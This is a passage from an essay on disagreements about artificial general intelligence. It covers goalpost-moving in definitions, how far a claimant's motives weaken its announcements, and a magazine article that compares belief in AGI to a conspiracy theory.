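A proponent and a critic can both reason correctly and still disagree more after seeing a single result. Their views move closer only after several independent results, and only if they agree on how strong each result is as evidence, which they often don't. For example, someone who thinks benchmarks predict performance at work will learn more from a high score than someone who doesn't.

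Uncertainty explains much of the disagreement over the intelligence explosion, AI 2027 and the dates in surveys. Nobody now argues about whether a computer can beat a chess champion, because that question is settled. But uncertainty alone can't explain why people who accepted the same test scores argued over whether Astra was AGI. There was real doubt about whether Astra could learn a job, but we also need Gallie's point about praise and the companies' interest in the answer to explain that dispute.

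### Moving the goalposts

People usually accuse critics of moving the goalposts. A critic names chess as a test of intelligence, a machine wins, and the critic names another test. Rehak (2025) makes the complaint from the critics' side in *AI Narrative Breakdown. A Critical Assessment of Power and Promise*. He observes that the milestones for AGI have moved from chess to generating text, and he presents this as one reason to doubt AGI.

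Replacing a test can be reasonable. Suppose Ben says any chatbot that can pass a bookkeeping exam will make a good clerk. One chatbot passes, then muddles the accounts in its first week. Ben can fairly replace the exam with a month's trial, because he wanted a good clerk all along and the exam was a poor way to find one. He should admit he was wrong about the exam. But if the chatbot then does a month's accounts without a mistake, and Ben says a real clerk must also care about the firm, he has changed what he means by "clerk".

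After Deep Blue's victory, critics had the same good reason to replace chess as a test of intelligence, but those who had expected a champion program to need general intelligence should have admitted they were wrong.

Rehak's own definition comes closer to changing the meaning. He describes AGI as a system supposed to have consciousness and emotions, whereas Gubrud had said in 1997 that it needn't be conscious. If AGI must have feelings, testing what a system can do will not be enough to show that it is AGI. Rehak also says that every existing system, including large language models, is "undoubtedly" built for a specific domain. That is hard to defend because a single model can write programs, discuss history and draft letters.

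Proponents also lower the bar. Many later definitions of AGI dropped the physical work that Minsky expected of a machine in 1970, and Musk announced superintelligence after a single mathematical proof. Tech Policy Press' *The Myth of AGI* says that definitions mostly suit their makers' economic arrangements or the mystique of a fringe ideology. That may explain some of the changes, but dropping physical tasks could also be a sensible way to study thinking separately from robotics.

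Gallie would have expected targets to move both up and down. In his imagined game, a team might raise or lower its targets, depending on which made its claim to be champions more persuasive.

Changing a forecast's date is different from changing the test. Heaven complains that when GPT-5 disappointed people in 2025, believers chose later dates instead of concluding that AGI was unattainable. But one disappointing model is a reason to expect AGI later, and only weak evidence that it will never come. Delaying the date becomes suspicious if people always do it and never say what would make them give up the forecast.

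### Explaining opponents by their motives

Throughout the table, people attribute their opponents' errors to fear, faith, money or status. Gallie and Gieryn both warned against relying on such explanations too quickly. Gallie thought good arguments could keep a dispute going forever, so a long dispute doesn't prove that anyone is rationalising. Gieryn denied that Tyndall had acted in bad faith. Science is both practical and theoretical, and Tyndall chose whichever true description helped his case.

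A motive is relevant when we have to take someone's word for something. Suppose we think there is a 20 per cent chance that a company has built AGI, by an agreed definition, and the company then announces that it has. If it would make the announcement nine times in ten when it was true and six times in ten when it was false, the chance should rise only to 27 per cent. If it would make the announcement only one time in ten when it was false, the chance should rise to 69 per cent. So a motive to exaggerate makes the announcement weaker evidence, but doesn't make it evidence that the company hasn't built AGI.

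A claimant's motive matters much less when outsiders can check the claim. Anthropic had plenty to gain from a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, but that hardly mattered once independent programs had verified every step. Motive matters more for its engineers' estimate that AI made them four times as productive, because that estimate rests on their own judgement.

Definitions are harder to check because no experiment can show that one is correct. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* compares a company that defines AGI in its own interest with a firm that writes its own safety standard. The standard may be sound, but someone independent should review it.

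Attributing a motive to someone doesn't answer their argument if anyone can examine its steps. Papert answered Dreyfus with his pair of equations, but his remarks about cowardice were not an answer. Thelot also offered a motive in place of an answer by comparing warnings about AI with old prophecies.

Heaven's article compares belief in AGI to a conspiracy theory. He says that a conspiracy theory needs a scheme flexible enough to survive failure, a better future that believers can reach by uncovering hidden truths, and a hope of salvation. He thinks AGI "just about checks all those boxes." He cites Jeremy Cohen of McMaster University, who studied a group in Arizona whose members believed they were immortal. When members died, including two of the founders, the group generally believed that every death was a suicide.

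Heaven adds that AGI isn't exactly a conspiracy theory and that he doesn't mean to dismiss the field's results. He also notes that believers don't accuse a secret group of holding AGI back. This is a large difference, because conspiracy theories normally explain missing evidence by saying that powerful people have hidden it. Heaven suggests instead that the hidden puppet masters may be the companies that profit from AGI, but their financial interest is public.

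Heaven put the charge that belief in AGI is a matter of faith to David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal, who called it "completely backwards". Krueger thought it took faith to believe that AGI won't come, though he allowed that nobody knows for sure. Ben Goertzel told Heaven that wise pundits had also dismissed human flight and electrical power. That is a weak defence, because pundits also dismissed many inventions that never worked. Krueger mostly returned the accusation, and neither remark gives a reason to expect AGI.

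A reader commenting on a repost of the article gave a better reply. The reader agreed that the chant "Feel the AGI!", which Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI reportedly led colleagues in, sounds cultish, but argued that people behave tribally about all sorts of ideas, including well-founded ones. The reader also pointed out that a machine need not be cleverer than any person to matter, if a data centre could do ten years of study every afternoon.

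Heaven's comparison fits best where believers explain away every failure, as the Arizona group did. The AI 2027 group instead published the predictions it got wrong and moved its dates later. Krueger told Heaven in 2025 that AGI was perhaps five years away. People can check that forecast in about 2030 if he first says what he would count as AGI.
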